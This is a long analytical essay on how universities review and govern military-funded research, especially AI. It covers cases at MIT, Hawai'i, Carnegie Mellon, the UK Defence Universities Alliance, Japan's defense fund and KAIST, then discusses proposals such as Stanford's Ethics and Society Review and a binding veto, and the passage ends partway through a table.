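In the early 1970s, after protests over secret military research at the University of Michigan's Willow Run Laboratories, the regents adopted a policy against classified research meant to destroy human life or incapacitate people. A committee reviewed proposals for classified work under this policy. Around the same time, the university turned Willow Run into an independent institute, much as Stanford had done with its own contract laboratory.

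The rule was similar to the clause on killing that Illinois State still has. The regents had adopted it by a binding vote, so administrators could not treat it as advice. However, it covered only classified research, so a professor with an unclassified grant for the same purpose did not have to go before the committee. The regents dropped the rule in the 1980s, after opinion on the board had changed.

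### The Navy laboratory in Hawai'i

The University of Hawai'i's regents have voted for the Navy's laboratory twice. Before the first vote, in 2007, the faculty senate advised against it, as did Denise Konan, then interim chancellor at Mānoa, after consulting the campus. The regents approved it after learning that dozens of the university's most productive researchers supported it, according to a university presentation described in a Honolulu Civil Beat article republished by the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes.

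The contract came up for renewal in September 2024, for up to $285 million over ten years. Six student senators testified against it, objecting to classified research, the use of Native Hawaiian land without consent, and helping a military that had harmed Indigenous people. Vassilis Syrmos, the vice president for research, said that the Navy's 2021 fuel spills into local drinking water had revived the anger of the early 2000s. The regents voted unanimously to let administrators finalize the contract. Joshua Faumuina, the interim student regent, shared the critics' concerns but said he would rather the money went to the university than to a weapons developer.

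Administrators called the contract a major source of federal funding. The laboratory brought in $15 million to $20 million a year, about 3 percent of the university's outside research money. The regents could have refused the contract without causing a financial crisis, so their vote probably reflected their view of the laboratory's value as well as the budget.

### Carnegie Mellon's Army task force

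On February 1, 2019, the Army opened its Artificial Intelligence Task Force at Carnegie Mellon to help universities and companies research military uses of AI. The vice president for research said the task force would work first on predictive maintenance and automated logistics, and that he expected the early projects to be unclassified. Faculty and students could choose whether to take part.

There is no sign that Carnegie Mellon consulted any faculty body before partnering with the Army on its AI Task Force. Robert Strauss, a professor of economics and public policy, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that he knew of no internal discussion, which he considered part of a decline in faculty governance (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Some students, faculty remain uneasy about CMU's Army AI Task Force* (2019)). He may have missed a consultation in another school. When reporters pressed the university's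 president, Farnam Jahanian, on whether an ethics committee had evaluated the partnership, he didn't answer directly, but said the task force would itself create a forum for discussing the ethics of military AI.

That forum might have been useful, but it could not have advised Carnegie Mellon on whether to host the task force, because the university had already agreed to. Student activist Wilson Ekern complained that the university had not asked for campus input or announced the plan. A vote or even a discussion in the faculty senate would have shown how the faculty felt about the plan, though opponents might still have lost.

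### Israeli defense money at MIT

Israel's defense ministry had funded research at MIT that included a project on autonomous robotic swarms, or groups of robots that coordinate with each other. In March 2024, an undergraduate referendum calling on MIT to stop such research passed with 63.7 percent in favor. The election that included the referendum drew 2,112 voters, or 46 percent of undergraduates, according to The Tech's *Undergraduate Association releases 2024 election results* (2024). At most about 1,350 students, or 29 percent of all undergraduates, can have voted yes.

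The graduate student union adopted a similar resolution in April. Supporters announced a 70.5 percent yes vote, but The Tech (2024) corrected its report to explain that this figure excluded abstentions. The graduate students objected to the use of their own labor for Israeli military objectives. They had a more direct stake than the undergraduates because many of them do the research that the grants fund.

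MIT told the undergraduates that their resolutions were not binding on the university and that faculty may seek funding for any research that complies with the law and MIT's policies. The chancellor's office later said that only three contracts with the Israeli military were active, worth $180,000 in total. Students had put the ministry's committed funding at more than $11 million in an opinion piece in The Tech, *No more MIT research for Israel’s Ministry of Defense* (2024). Both figures could be right, since the larger may cover many years of grants and the smaller only the contracts still running.

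Students then used an internal MIT database to look up grants, and MIT shut it down, according to *MIT Shuts Down Internal Grant Database*, an article from the American news site The Intercept that AURDIP reposted. The Tech retracted an opinion article about the Israeli-funded work of Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's AI laboratory. The Intercept (2025) reported that The Tech's publisher cited hostile rhetoric and action against Rus and her laboratory. The article's writers complained that the editors had withdrawn publicly verifiable facts.

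In September 2025 a professor withdrew from an Israeli military grant after hearing from student protesters. Mila Halgren, a postdoctoral researcher who welcomed the decision, told The Intercept (2025) that it was one of the only known cases of student pressure ending an Israeli tie. The referendums may have contributed, but they were held more than a year earlier, and MIT had rejected their demand. As far as the record shows, the students persuaded one researcher but did not change MIT's policy.

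Graduate workers at Cornell passed a referendum that commits their union to supporting members who refuse funding tied to Israel, according to Middle East Eye's *Cornell student union pledges solidarity with Palestine and commits to BDS movement*. Cornell can still accept the money, though the work could become harder to staff.

### The Defence Universities Alliance

The Defence Universities Alliance, which Bristol joined in July 2026, has 35 members. (The University of Oxford counted 34 in its announcement.) The members have signed a charter, in which the Ministry of Defence sets out what they promise. Besides growing their defense research, they agree to:

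- publicize their defense-related research and the importance of supporting defense
- promote defense careers as part of balanced, impartial careers guidance, and support arms companies and the armed forces in attending careers events
- help provide courses that defense needs, and train people who already work in the sector
- meet a standard for research security and resist foreign interference
- follow the national code on research integrity

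In return the Ministry of Defence offers strategic direction, a chance to influence its research and skills policy, and better access to companies, officials and ministers. It offers no money so far, but its *Defence Universities Alliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) raises the possibility of funding reserved for members. Universities may leave the alliance at any time without penalty.

The promise to publicize defense research could help critics at universities like Bristol, who now rely on freedom of information requests. But a university could keep that promise by publishing a few favorable news stories, without listing its contracts.

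Universities had some reason to commit early. The government announced the alliance in September 2025, and early the next year England's higher education regulator ran a funding competition that gave extra points for willingness to join, according to Salmon's *The Defence Universities Alliance opens for business*. Formal applications opened on April 20, 2026, and closed on May 19. Applicants had to declare that they intended to sign the charter and supply evidence of their existing defense work. The Ministry of Defence did not ask in its guidance whether a senate, the staff or the students had agreed. Government officials scored the applications, and a panel led by the ministry chose the members. The ministry had planned for up to 20 founding members but accepted 35.

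A university's absence from the Defence Universities Alliance does not show that it objected, because the ministry rejected some universities. Imperial College London applied and was rejected, according to Carrillo (2026), in *Imperial was rejected from the Defence Universities Alliance. We don’t know why*.

Student representatives have complained about how several universities joined the Defence Universities Alliance. At University College London (UCL), student officers asked the provost to withdraw the university's expression of interest and to consult students and staff before going further, but UCL joined anyway. Musgrove (2026), in *UCL joins Defence Universities Alliance despite backlash*, quotes an email from the vice-provost's office saying that the application had only "described our current activities and capabilities" and so did not commit UCL to anything new. This seems inconsistent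 with the alliance's charter, in which members promise to grow their defense research. The email also said that UCL would continue its ethical review of individual projects. That is a better answer, although UCL's reviewers are now in the same position as Bristol's.

At Glasgow, the students' representative council said the university had joined without consulting it, and asked to see the application. A union branch at Sheffield wanted the university to survey all academic staff about its links to the arms industry.

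Swansea University joined a UK defence alliance although its staff union had voted against membership (Peters, 2026, *Swansea University drops arms jobs pledge, joins MoD alliance*, reported in September). The University and College Union branch at Cardiff, the other Welsh member, also passed a motion against membership (Mansfield, 2026, *Staff push back against Welsh universities joining UK defence alliance*). The union can bargain over its members' pay and conditions but has no formal say over which alliances their employer joins.

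Swansea had also dropped a pledge in its older careers policy not to knowingly devise marketing campaigns for jobs that contribute to the harmful effects of the arms, tobacco, mining and fossil fuel industries. Arms companies could still post vacancies on its jobs board under that policy. A university would struggle to keep the pledge while promoting defense careers, as the charter requires. Swansea may have had other reasons for the change, since it also affected fossil fuel companies. Staff and students had campaigned for ethical careers advice, and the change showed them that administrators could withdraw it.

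### Whether to hold a vote

Supporters of votes argue that some military agreements commit the whole university. A professor's grant mostly concerns her own group, but an alliance or a designated laboratory uses everyone's reputation. Supporters also argue that a wider vote would make the decision more legitimate, because the officials who negotiate these agreements may gain from them.

How well a vote represents a university depends on who votes. The 29 percent of MIT undergraduates who may have supported the referendum can't easily claim to speak for other students, let alone the faculty. A union branch represents only its members. Hawai'i's regents, whom an elected governor appoints, can reasonably claim to represent the people who own a public university. The objection that voters don't represent the university is much weaker against an elected academic senate, which already has a part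 in governing research. It also doesn't excuse Carnegie Mellon's administrators for not consulting the faculty senate, since they could have asked for its advice and kept the final decision.

Votes also bring publicity, because someone has to describe the proposal and defend it. At Harvard, where administrators had planned no faculty vote, both committees kept their recommendations secret. The RUSI commentary *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?* notes that critics want members of the British alliance to publish the minutes of their decisions to join. A senate vote would have produced much of that record, though a university could publish the documents without voting. Publicity can also do harm when a campaign focuses on one person, as Rus's case suggests. Voters can reduce that danger by deciding on rules and partnerships rather than on named professors.

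The most serious argument against votes is that a majority could stop a colleague from doing lawful research. David McClain, the University of Hawai'i's president when the laboratory was first approved, said he favored supporting individual scholars however unpopular their interests. MIT gave the students a similar answer. The argument is strong in MIT's case because the resolutions called for an end to all research ties with the Israeli military, including grants that individual professors had won.

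The argument applies much less to institutional commitments. Harvard's professors could take Cambridge Project money whether or not the university became a sponsor. British academics can still work with the Ministry of Defence if their university stays out of the alliance, as the ministry says. A senate vote against joining would therefore not have affected any professor's grants. UCL's provost, Michael Spence, defended membership by arguing that security researchers should have the same opportunities and funding as everyone else. His case would be much stronger if the ministry reserved money for members, and universities might then find it costly to leave.

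Voters may also know too little. The Stanford professors who objected to the Army center had not seen its approved proposal. In Hawai'i, Neil Abercrombie, a regent and former governor, said it was offensive to suggest that professors were secretly developing weapons at the laboratory. The students could not check whether they were, because part of the work was classified. But administrations often cause this ignorance. MIT closed a database that would have helped people reach an informed opinion, and Harvard's professors could not study a recommendation because they had never seen it. Boards also depend on administrators for information, and nobody considers that a reason to stop them voting. Where work is classified, though, a whole faculty could not judge it project by project even with goodwill on all sides, so a vote on whether to accept classified work at all makes more sense.

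The timing of votes is harder to fix. A vote on an existing grant threatens students' salaries, and the aerial-images project would end before most senates had finished debating it. Calls for small grants also leave too little time for a ballot. Large agreements allow more time. British universities had about seven months between the announcement of the alliance and the opening of applications, and Bristol's trustees discussed defense research during that period. Long contracts also expire, so Hawai'i's students could testify before the regents renewed the laboratory's contract. The alliance has no expiry date, but members can leave at any time, so a senate could ask for a debate at its next meeting. Oxford's academics have the best chance of forcing a debate, because Congregation can vote on a resolution that the university's leaders oppose.

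## Pressure from outside the university: Japan and South Korea

Oxford's Congregation can force a debate because the university's own rules give it that power. A national academy or a group of foreign professors has no such power, but it can still change what a university does. Outside pressure here means an attempt to influence a university's defense work by people who have no authority over the contract, and so can't refuse a proposal or attach conditions to it. They can ask the university to review its projects, as Japan's national academy did in 2017, or boycott it over one project, as a group of AI researchers did to a South Korean university in 2018. Such pressure can lead a university to create its own review. If it takes the place of a review, the check lasts only as long as the pressure does.

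### The Science Council's request

The Science Council of Japan was founded in 1949. It has 210 members and about 2,000 associates and represents some 840,000 scientists, according to *Grand débat autour de la recherche à des fins militaires*, a French foreign ministry note published by France Diplomatie. In 1950 the council declared that it would never take part in research for war, and in 1967 it made a similar declaration about research for military purposes. Both declarations were reactions to what Japanese scientists had done in the Second World War.

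In 2015 the procurement agency of Japan's defense ministry opened a fund for basic research, the National Security Technology Research Promotion program. Universities, public research institutes and companies can all apply. Azonuma (2015), an agency official, explained in *防衛省によるデュアルユース技術取り込みのための新たな仕組み* that the line between civilian and defense technology had blurred and that the ministry wanted to bring in good dual-use work. The budget began at ¥300 million, doubled the next year and then rose to ¥11 billion for 2017, according to an editorial in The Japan Times (2017).

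The council set up a committee to decide whether its old declarations still made sense. One member, Takashi Onishi, was president of a university that had won a grant in the fund's first round. The committee's chair, the political scientist Atsushi Sugita, told reporters that people could take an end to the ban as permission for a range of purposes, which might become uncontrollable (The Japan Times (2017)).

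The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) reaffirmed both declarations in March 2017. The council's main objections to the fund were that the ministry chose projects for their likely use in future defense equipment, and that its own officials, rather than outside experts, managed the research while it was under way. The council asked every university and research institute to "create a system to review research proposals" that might serve military security. Reviewers were to consider a proposal's objectives, methods and potential applications and judge whether it was appropriate "both technologically and ethically".

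This review is broader than most used elsewhere. American human-subjects boards must leave out potential applications, while the council's wording covers any research with a possible military use, whoever pays for it. But the statement was not binding, as a news report on the draft, reposted by the blog Pacific Sentinel (2017), had already noted, and the council gave universities no model procedure or deadline. German universities got much more help with their misuse committees, which a national academy had also recommended. When the Science Council asked institutions in 2018 what they had done, many still had no review procedure.

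The ministry disputed the claim that it interfered in the research it funded. *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021) lists the ministry's terms: researchers may publish freely, they receive no secrets, the ministry will not classify their results, and its program officers will not intervene in the research. A grant on those terms would pass Stanford's openness rule, but the terms do not address the council's first complaint, which was about the purpose of the funding.

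Some universities refused to take part. Kansai University and Hosei University banned applications in the months before the statement. Hokkaido University had held a grant since 2016 for research on reducing water friction on ships, but in 2018 it gave up the last year of funding, citing the council. A ban is easier to run than a review because nobody has to judge proposals, and it is also easier to lift.

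### Applications since 2015

Japan's defense ministry published yearly counts of applicants up to 2025 in *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025). The 2026 counts come from *〈社説〉大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), an editorial in the regional newspaper Shinano Mainichi Shimbun. The 2026 budget comes from *日本“军事研究”资助应征数激增* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relays a report from Japan's Kyodo news agency.

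| Fiscal year | University applications | All applications | University share | Budget (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 109 | 53% | 0.3 |
| 2016 | 23 | 44 | 52% | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 22 | 104 | 21% | 11.0 |
| 2018 | 12 | 73 | 16% | 10.1 |
| 2019 | 9 | 101 | 9% | 10.1 |
| 2020 | 9 | 120 | 8% | 9.5 |
| 2021 | 12 | 91 | 13% | 10.1 |
| 2022 | 11 | 102 | 11% | 10.1 |
| 2023 | 23 | 119 | 19% | 11.2 |
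| 2024 | 44 | 203 | 22% | 10.4 |
| 2025 | 123 | 340 | 36% | 11.4 |
| 2026 | 291 | 560 | 52% | 12.9 |

University applications fell from 58 to 9, more likely because the ministry had funded only 9 of the 109 proposals in the first round than because of the council's statement. Most of the fall came in 2016, a year before the statement, and applications from companies dropped just as steeply that year.

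The 2017 applications are better evidence of the council's influence. The budget grew eighteenfold that year, and applications rose from 10 to 55 among companies and from 11 to 27 among public institutes, but universities submitted one fewer than the year before. Their share of applications then kept shrinking until 2020. The council's debate and the bars that came with it are the most obvious explanations for why universities held back. The new money may explain part of the difference, since much of it went into grants of up to ¥2 billion over five years, which probably suit a company better than a single professor.

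### The return of the universities

University applications almost tripled in 2025 and more than doubled in 2026. Universities won 20 of the ministry's 49 awards in 2025 and 30 of its 47 in 2026. Defense minister Shinjiro Koizumi said that academia's attitude to defense had clearly changed, according to J-CAST News's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026).

A change in the form of the money seems to have started the rise in university applications. Until 2025 the fund paid only for research done under contract for the ministry. That year it added subsidies for research that the applicants run themselves. According to the ministry's list of the 2025 awards, *令和７年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 応募概要*, universities filed 88 of their 123 applications for subsidies and 35 for contracts, down from 44 for contracts the year before. Sixteen of their 20 awards were subsidies. The subsidies removed much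 of what the council had objected to in 2017, at least about who manages the research, but the fund's purpose stayed the same.

The reluctance about contracts did not last. In 2026 the ministry awarded only 14 subsidies in total, so at least 16 of the 30 university awards must have been contracts, up from four in 2025.

Money also mattered. The state has cut its grants to national universities since 2004, which the Shinano Mainichi's editorial writers compare to starving the universities out in a siege. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) also cites financial pressure, along with geopolitical instability.

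The council had meanwhile softened its own position. Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University told the South China Morning Post that its view of dual-use technology had been more balanced since 2022, according to Mulko (2026), *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования*, an article for Russian state media. The council had also been in a long dispute with the government. In 2020 the prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six scholars whom the council had nominated as members. In June 2025 parliament passed a law that turned the council from a state body into a separate corporation, starting in October 2026. The government said this would make the council more independent. The Shinano Mainichi argues that it gives the government more room to intervene and weakened academics' ability to resist military research.

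The reorganization came too late to be the main cause. Applications for 2025 closed in May of that year, before the law passed, and the 2026 round closed months before the new corporation existed. The threat to the council may have discouraged it from repeating its request to universities, but many professors had already started applying.

Universities that had relied on a ban now had to decide quickly what would replace it. Shinshu University, in Nagano, banned applications until November 2025 because the research results might have military uses. A year later it had three awards, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at ordinary pressure. The university says it reviewed the applications strictly, but the Shinano Mainichi reports that it has not explained how and that its leaders did not engage with the staff and students who objected. Hokkaido University, which had returned money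 in 2018, won one of the fund's largest contracts in 2024 and another in 2025.

Nagoya University's *令和8年度安全保障技術研究推進制度(委託・補助)* (2026), a notice to its researchers, told anyone who wanted to join an application to contact a research security office about three weeks ahead, which means some kind of review takes place before submission. But the office handles security, and the council had asked for a judgment on ethics. Nagoya's Peace Charter, adopted in 1987, rejects research for war. When the university won its first award from the fund, for work on next-generation communications, opponents held a rally in the city. One of them, the emeritus professor Junosuke Yasukawa, said the charter had never acknowledged the university's own part in the war, and he thought this was why Nagoya had ended up in this situation (China National Radio's *日本民间团体集会 反对大学研究用于军事目的* (2026)).

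Japan's defense ministry plans to commission weapons research from universities starting in fiscal 2027, according to Shimbun Akahata's *武器開発研究 大学に委託/軍事研究所設置も狙う 防衛省の下請け機関化* (2026). Akahata is the Communist Party's newspaper and campaigns against such research. The plan also still depends on next year's budget. If it goes ahead, universities could no longer reassure critics that the ministry's money pays only for basic research.

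### The AI projects in the Japanese fund

AI was first and the control of several unmanned vehicles at once was fourth in the ministry's draft list of 23 research themes for 2026, *令和８年度公募に係る研究テーマ案*. But medicine, which was new that year, received the most awards, with 11 of the 47, followed by materials with seven and energy with six.

Two of the university projects funded in 2025 have AI in their titles. At the Institute of Science Tokyo, researchers are developing a sensor that draws microbes through a tiny hole and uses AI to identify each one from the change in electric current. They hope people will use it in disasters, hospitals and daily life. At Kitasato University, a group is applying machine learning to public data on gene activity to learn how genes interact and which ones a drug might target. The robotics projects have clearer military uses. In 2024 the fund supported the Kyushu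 Institute of Technology's work on radio communication that would let underwater robots cooperate.

A committee that followed the council's advice would probably approve both AI projects after a short discussion. The microbe sensor could detect a biological attack, but few people would object to that. The reviewers might miss that the ministry makes its own assessment of military uses after a project ends. The project's program officer reports on how the defense side could use the results and circulates the report within the agency, according to the ministry's 2023 review, *安全保障技術研究推進制度*. In its guide for applicants, *安全保障技術研究推進制度のご案内*, the ministry also excludes research that seeks only truth for its own sake, so the "basic research" it funds must have some prospect of use.

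The computer scientist with the aerial images could apply under the AI theme. Outside experts, many of them professors, would judge her proposal for the ministry on scientific and technical grounds, and she would answer a ministry questionnaire on research security (*研究セキュリティに関する質問票*). Only her university could ask what the detector might be used for, and whether it did would depend on any review process it had set up since 2017.

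### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's leading universities, opened a research center on defense and AI with Hanwha Systems. The company belongs to Hanwha, a large arms maker that has produced cluster munitions, which most countries have banned by treaty. The center's announced topics were command and decision systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training, and object recognition and tracking. The Korea Times reported that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms.

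Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales in Australia, asked KAIST for an explanation and got no assurance. On April 4 he published a letter signed by more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from about 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join any project with it until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Government delegates were due to discuss such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva the following week.

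KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and would do no research that violated human dignity, including work on weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh and the other signatories accepted this and called off the boycott within a week.

The researchers got everything they had asked for. They had not asked KAIST to close the center, and it stayed open with the same partner. They accepted the president's promise without asking for a committee, the contract or any way to check compliance, so anyone who later wanted to know whether the center was keeping the promise would have had to ask KAIST.

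The promise was also narrower than the headlines suggested. It had the same gap as the European Defence Fund's red line, because KAIST could work on an object-tracking system without breaking the promise, even if Hanwha later built the system into a weapon. Shin may have given up very little, since he maintained that the center had never meant to build such weapons. If so, the boycott mainly forced KAIST to say in public what it had failed to say in a private reply. A public commitment is still useful, because a KAIST professor could quote it against a later proposal.

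### Whether reputation can do the work of review

Some people conclude from cases like KAIST's that universities don't need a special review for military work, because they depend on their reputation and will avoid projects that would damage it. This argument has some merit. The boycott took days, while Stanford's committee took about a year to report on the Army center. The signatories gained nothing from Hanwha's money, so they were more independent than any research office, and they knew the technology better than most ethics committees would.

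But the KAIST boycott relied on conditions that ordinary grants seldom meet. The signatories were objecting to a single named project with "defense" and AI in its title, and a newspaper article had described its aim as autonomous arms. The aerial-images grant would be one line in a list of awards. A president could also meet the signatories' demand in one sentence. It is harder to state briefly what the computer scientist should promise, because she is going to publish her detector and cannot control who uses it.

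KAIST also needed its foreign colleagues. It competes internationally for staff, students and research partners, and the people threatening to stay away were among the most famous in the field. A university that recruits mostly at home, or an affiliated laboratory whose staff need security clearances, is less vulnerable to a boycott. The threat also required little of the signatories, because it covered one university for a few days. Nobody could keep up a boycott of the 19 or more universities with grants from Japan's fund, or of every American department with a defense contract, without cutting ties with much of the field.

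Public attention is also uneven. Korea University had helped develop the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border with North Korea that could track people and fire at them. That project began in 2003 and was much closer to an autonomous weapon than anything KAIST had announced, but it drew no comparable boycott. The international campaign against such weapons started only in 2013. Reputational pressure works only on projects that people have heard of and already care about, which gives a university a reason to announce its next center more quietly. A boycott also penalizes people who weren't involved. The signatories refused to work with any part of KAIST, including researchers who had never dealt with Hanwha.

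The larger difficulty is that a university has a reputation with several audiences that want different things. In 2018 KAIST was worried about its reputation among AI researchers abroad. The ministry behind Britain's Defence Universities Alliance wants universities to publicize their defense research, and the Pentagon wants universities to cut foreign ties. In Japan, a university that took military money in 2017 risked criticism from the national academy, but in 2026 the defense minister publicly welcomed applicants for such money. A university guided only by its reputation would have followed each audience in turn, as many Japanese universities did.

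Pressure can still lead to better review if the people applying it ask for a review procedure and have the leverage to get one. The Science Council asked for a procedure but could not make universities adopt it. Walsh and his colleagues had enough leverage over KAIST to get a procedure, but they asked for a promise instead. They could have asked KAIST to let an independent committee read the center's contracts and report each year on whether every project kept to the promise. Shin would have found that harder to grant in a day, and the signatories would have had to hold out longer.

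## Proposals for stronger review

A committee that read KAIST's contracts every year would have been a stronger check than a president's promise. Several researchers have proposed similar procedures for universities in general, ranging from ethics training to a veto that administrators could not overturn. One of these procedures has been running at Stanford since 2020.

### Treating military money like industry money

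Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities to handle military funding as many already handle industry funding, with substantial ethics training for researchers and oversight by administrators. For industry funding, these measures are meant to stop companies from biasing the research they pay for or damaging public trust in the university. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want clear rules about which military projects are acceptable. They do not ask universities to give up military funding, and they see little threat in defense-funded work far removed from combat, but they worry about AI projects that lead quickly to deadlier weapons.

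Defense sponsorship would trigger this oversight, so it would extend review to every defense grant, including the aerial-images grant and grants for basic research. But the proposal does little for independence, because administrators would run the oversight and they also want the grants. It includes no committee and no power to refuse a grant.

The comparison with industry has limits. A drug company may want a particular result, so a university checks whether the professor owns shares in the company and whether the company can edit the paper. The Air Force has no reason to want a biased study of object recognition, because it needs a detector that works. A computer scientist it funds would easily pass a conflict-of-interest check, but critics would still worry about how the Air Force might use her accurate results. Only rules about which projects are acceptable could address that concern,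 and universities would have to write them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call their measure simple to implement, but Bristol took more than a year to produce a framework for its defense partners.

### Assessing the risk early

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, a 2025 article in Research Ethics, Andreas Brenneis focuses on the research rather than its sponsor. He argues that safeguards have to start early in the research process because AI is so hard to govern later. Such a review would also cover projects with civilian funding and give reviewers better information while researchers could still change the design.

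An assessment still needs criteria. Hähnel's *Conceptualizing dual use* proposes classifying and evaluating dual-use risks along three dimensions. A shared scheme could help two committees reach similar decisions about similar projects, whereas the German guiding questions largely leave those decisions to judgment. Better assessment would inform reviewers without giving them more power. If they rated the aerial-images project a moderate risk, someone would still have to decide whether that risk was acceptable when the Air Force was paying, and what to do if it wasn't.

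### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review ties an assessment to money. It began with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which does not release funds until the researchers complete the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the steps:

1. Applicants submit a short statement about the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also explain how the design will reduce those risks.
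2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes on the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. They score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases.
4. The panel either clears the project with comments or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel sends HAI a recommendation, and HAI makes the final decision.

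The second half of the statement is there because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue it was unlikely. Panelists' first comments are anonymous, which makes it easier to criticize a colleague.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panelists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Dual use came up in ten of the researchers' statements and eight of the panel's responses.

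One of the small projects closely resembled the aerial-images project. Its researchers wanted to build models to analyze images of the earth's surface for sustainability work. They acknowledged that military and intelligence agencies in authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such agencies could already afford to collect their own data, and promised to focus only on sustainability. The panelists answered that naming a possible misuse does not prevent it, but they cleared the project without requiring a reply.

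After the first year, 58 percent of the researchers who answered a survey said the review had influenced their project's design. Only 23 of the 35 small projects responded, so the estimate is imprecise. *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent. In interviews, four of 16 researchers identified a concrete change, and two of them described significant ones. One engineering group was considering reorganizing its project around privacy. Everyone surveyed was willing to go through the review again, although 37 percent of those who had not had to respond to the panel would repeat the review only if HAI required it.

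These results are encouraging but rely on researchers' self-reports. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because of the review. Nobody has shown that the projects did less harm.

The requirement improves coverage. Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. Germany's misuse committees together reported fewer cases in eight years. The comparison is rough because the German committees look only for security-relevant research, but 61 percent of the HAI projects raised a risk of deliberate misuse.

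### Could it cover defense grants?

The review still covers HAI's own money. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 awards of up to $75,000, and the panel's recommendations are one of seven selection criteria. The Air Force would decide when to release the money for a defense grant, and it has not agreed to wait for a Stanford panel. A university could have the same leverage over a defense grant if it refused to sign, or to open an account for the project, until its own panel had finished.

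The panel could review projects before the award, while the defense agency checks the researchers' foreign ties. It would then see only projects likely to go ahead, and would spend no time on the many that agencies reject.

Stanford's statement asks researchers about harm to society but not about the sponsor's aims, so it would have to change for defense research. A defense version could require researchers to attach the call for proposals and explain what the agency wants from the work. The review panel would also have to avoid conditions that endanger the fundamental research exclusion, such as delayed publication. It could safely ask a computer scientist to document how badly a detector performs on people and vehicles.

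Objections to the sponsor would be harder to resolve, because the review works by finding ways to reduce risks. Researchers can add privacy protections or test a model in Africa, but no change to the design would satisfy a panelist who objects to working for the Air Force. The researchers in the sustainability project could promise to avoid military uses, whereas the computer scientist could hardly promise that to a military sponsor. Even in the first year, at least one panelist wanted to veto several projects. A panel reviewing defense grants would face such disagreement far more often, and would need to know in advance whether it could recommend against a project because of its sponsor.

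Stanford would also have to reconcile the review with its own principles, which call for allocating resources without speculating about immoral uses. HAI's panel already speculates about such uses, though mostly to advise researchers.

### A binding veto

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) object to ethics review that is only advisory. They argue that ethics statements let an institution document its concerns and then proceed as planned, and that nobody in the chain from funder to user has both the authority and the duty to stop a harmful project. They propose a committee whose refusals administrators cannot overturn.

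A defense grant would trigger the procedure automatically. Within ten days of learning of the award, the grants or technology transfer office would write a memo on how the military might use the work. The committee would then have 30 days to decide, and if it missed the deadline, the project could go ahead. In one version, the committee would have eight members: three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. Five votes would be enough for a veto. Researchers could appeal, and the committee would reconsider every veto each year.

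This proposal would be stronger than almost any review now in use in its coverage, power and visibility to outsiders. The committee would publish its decisions and reasons, and community organizations would choose their own representatives. But the memo would come from an office that wants the grant, and it would come after the award, much later in the process than the faculty council's vote at the University of Washington.

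The grounds for a veto are less clear. In the main text, Sahoo and colleagues give "credible military integration" as an example, which could describe most applied defense grants. A sample rule in an appendix requires both a direct application to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and a sign of military involvement, such as defense funding. The aerial-images project would go ahead under the sample rule because it has no direct application to such weapons, but the committee could stop it under the broader wording.

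They are also inconsistent about publication. They say that a veto should apply to the transfer and use of research, never to inquiry or publication, yet they suggest that funders could require committee review before publication and that facial recognition papers could have gone through such a review. Limiting the veto to transfer and use protects academic freedom but leaves the committee little to control in AI, because anyone can use a published method and its code. They propose partly closing this gap with licenses that restrict use, but concede that people can copy and redistribute software outside a repository's control.

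Advocates of stronger review also want more disclosure at AI conferences, some of which already conduct ethics reviews. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that the NeurIPS conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others conditionally. Sponsors have usually paid for the research before a conference reviews it, so a conference can influence how researchers present the work but not whether a university takes the money.

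### What the veto model assumes

Sahoo and colleagues illustrate their argument with a toy model. It begins with the idea that responsibility gets diluted. If *n* actors share responsibility for a project, each has 1/*n* of it, and every additional actor also has to cooperate, with probability α. The share that anyone can enforce is then

enforceability = α^(*n* − 1) / *n*

Their default values, six actors and a probability of 0.95, give 0.95^5 / 6, or about 0.13. Most of the drop comes from dividing by six, since even perfect cooperation would give only 0.17. For a system with a veto, they set enforceability to 1.

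In the model, restraint measures how far institutions hold back from military work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a veto, each institution weighs the money it could gain against the prestige and cost of holding back, and it gains more when its rivals show restraint. With the default values, every institution settles at 0.15. With a veto, restraint equals the enforced level the model's user enters.

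The model then multiplies enforceability, restraint and the amount of ethics review, which also runs from 0 to 1. The product is the share of harm prevented, out of a starting harm of 100. The table shows the results for the default enforced level of 0 and for 0.8, chosen only as an illustration.

| | No veto | Veto, enforced level 0 | Veto, enforced level 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
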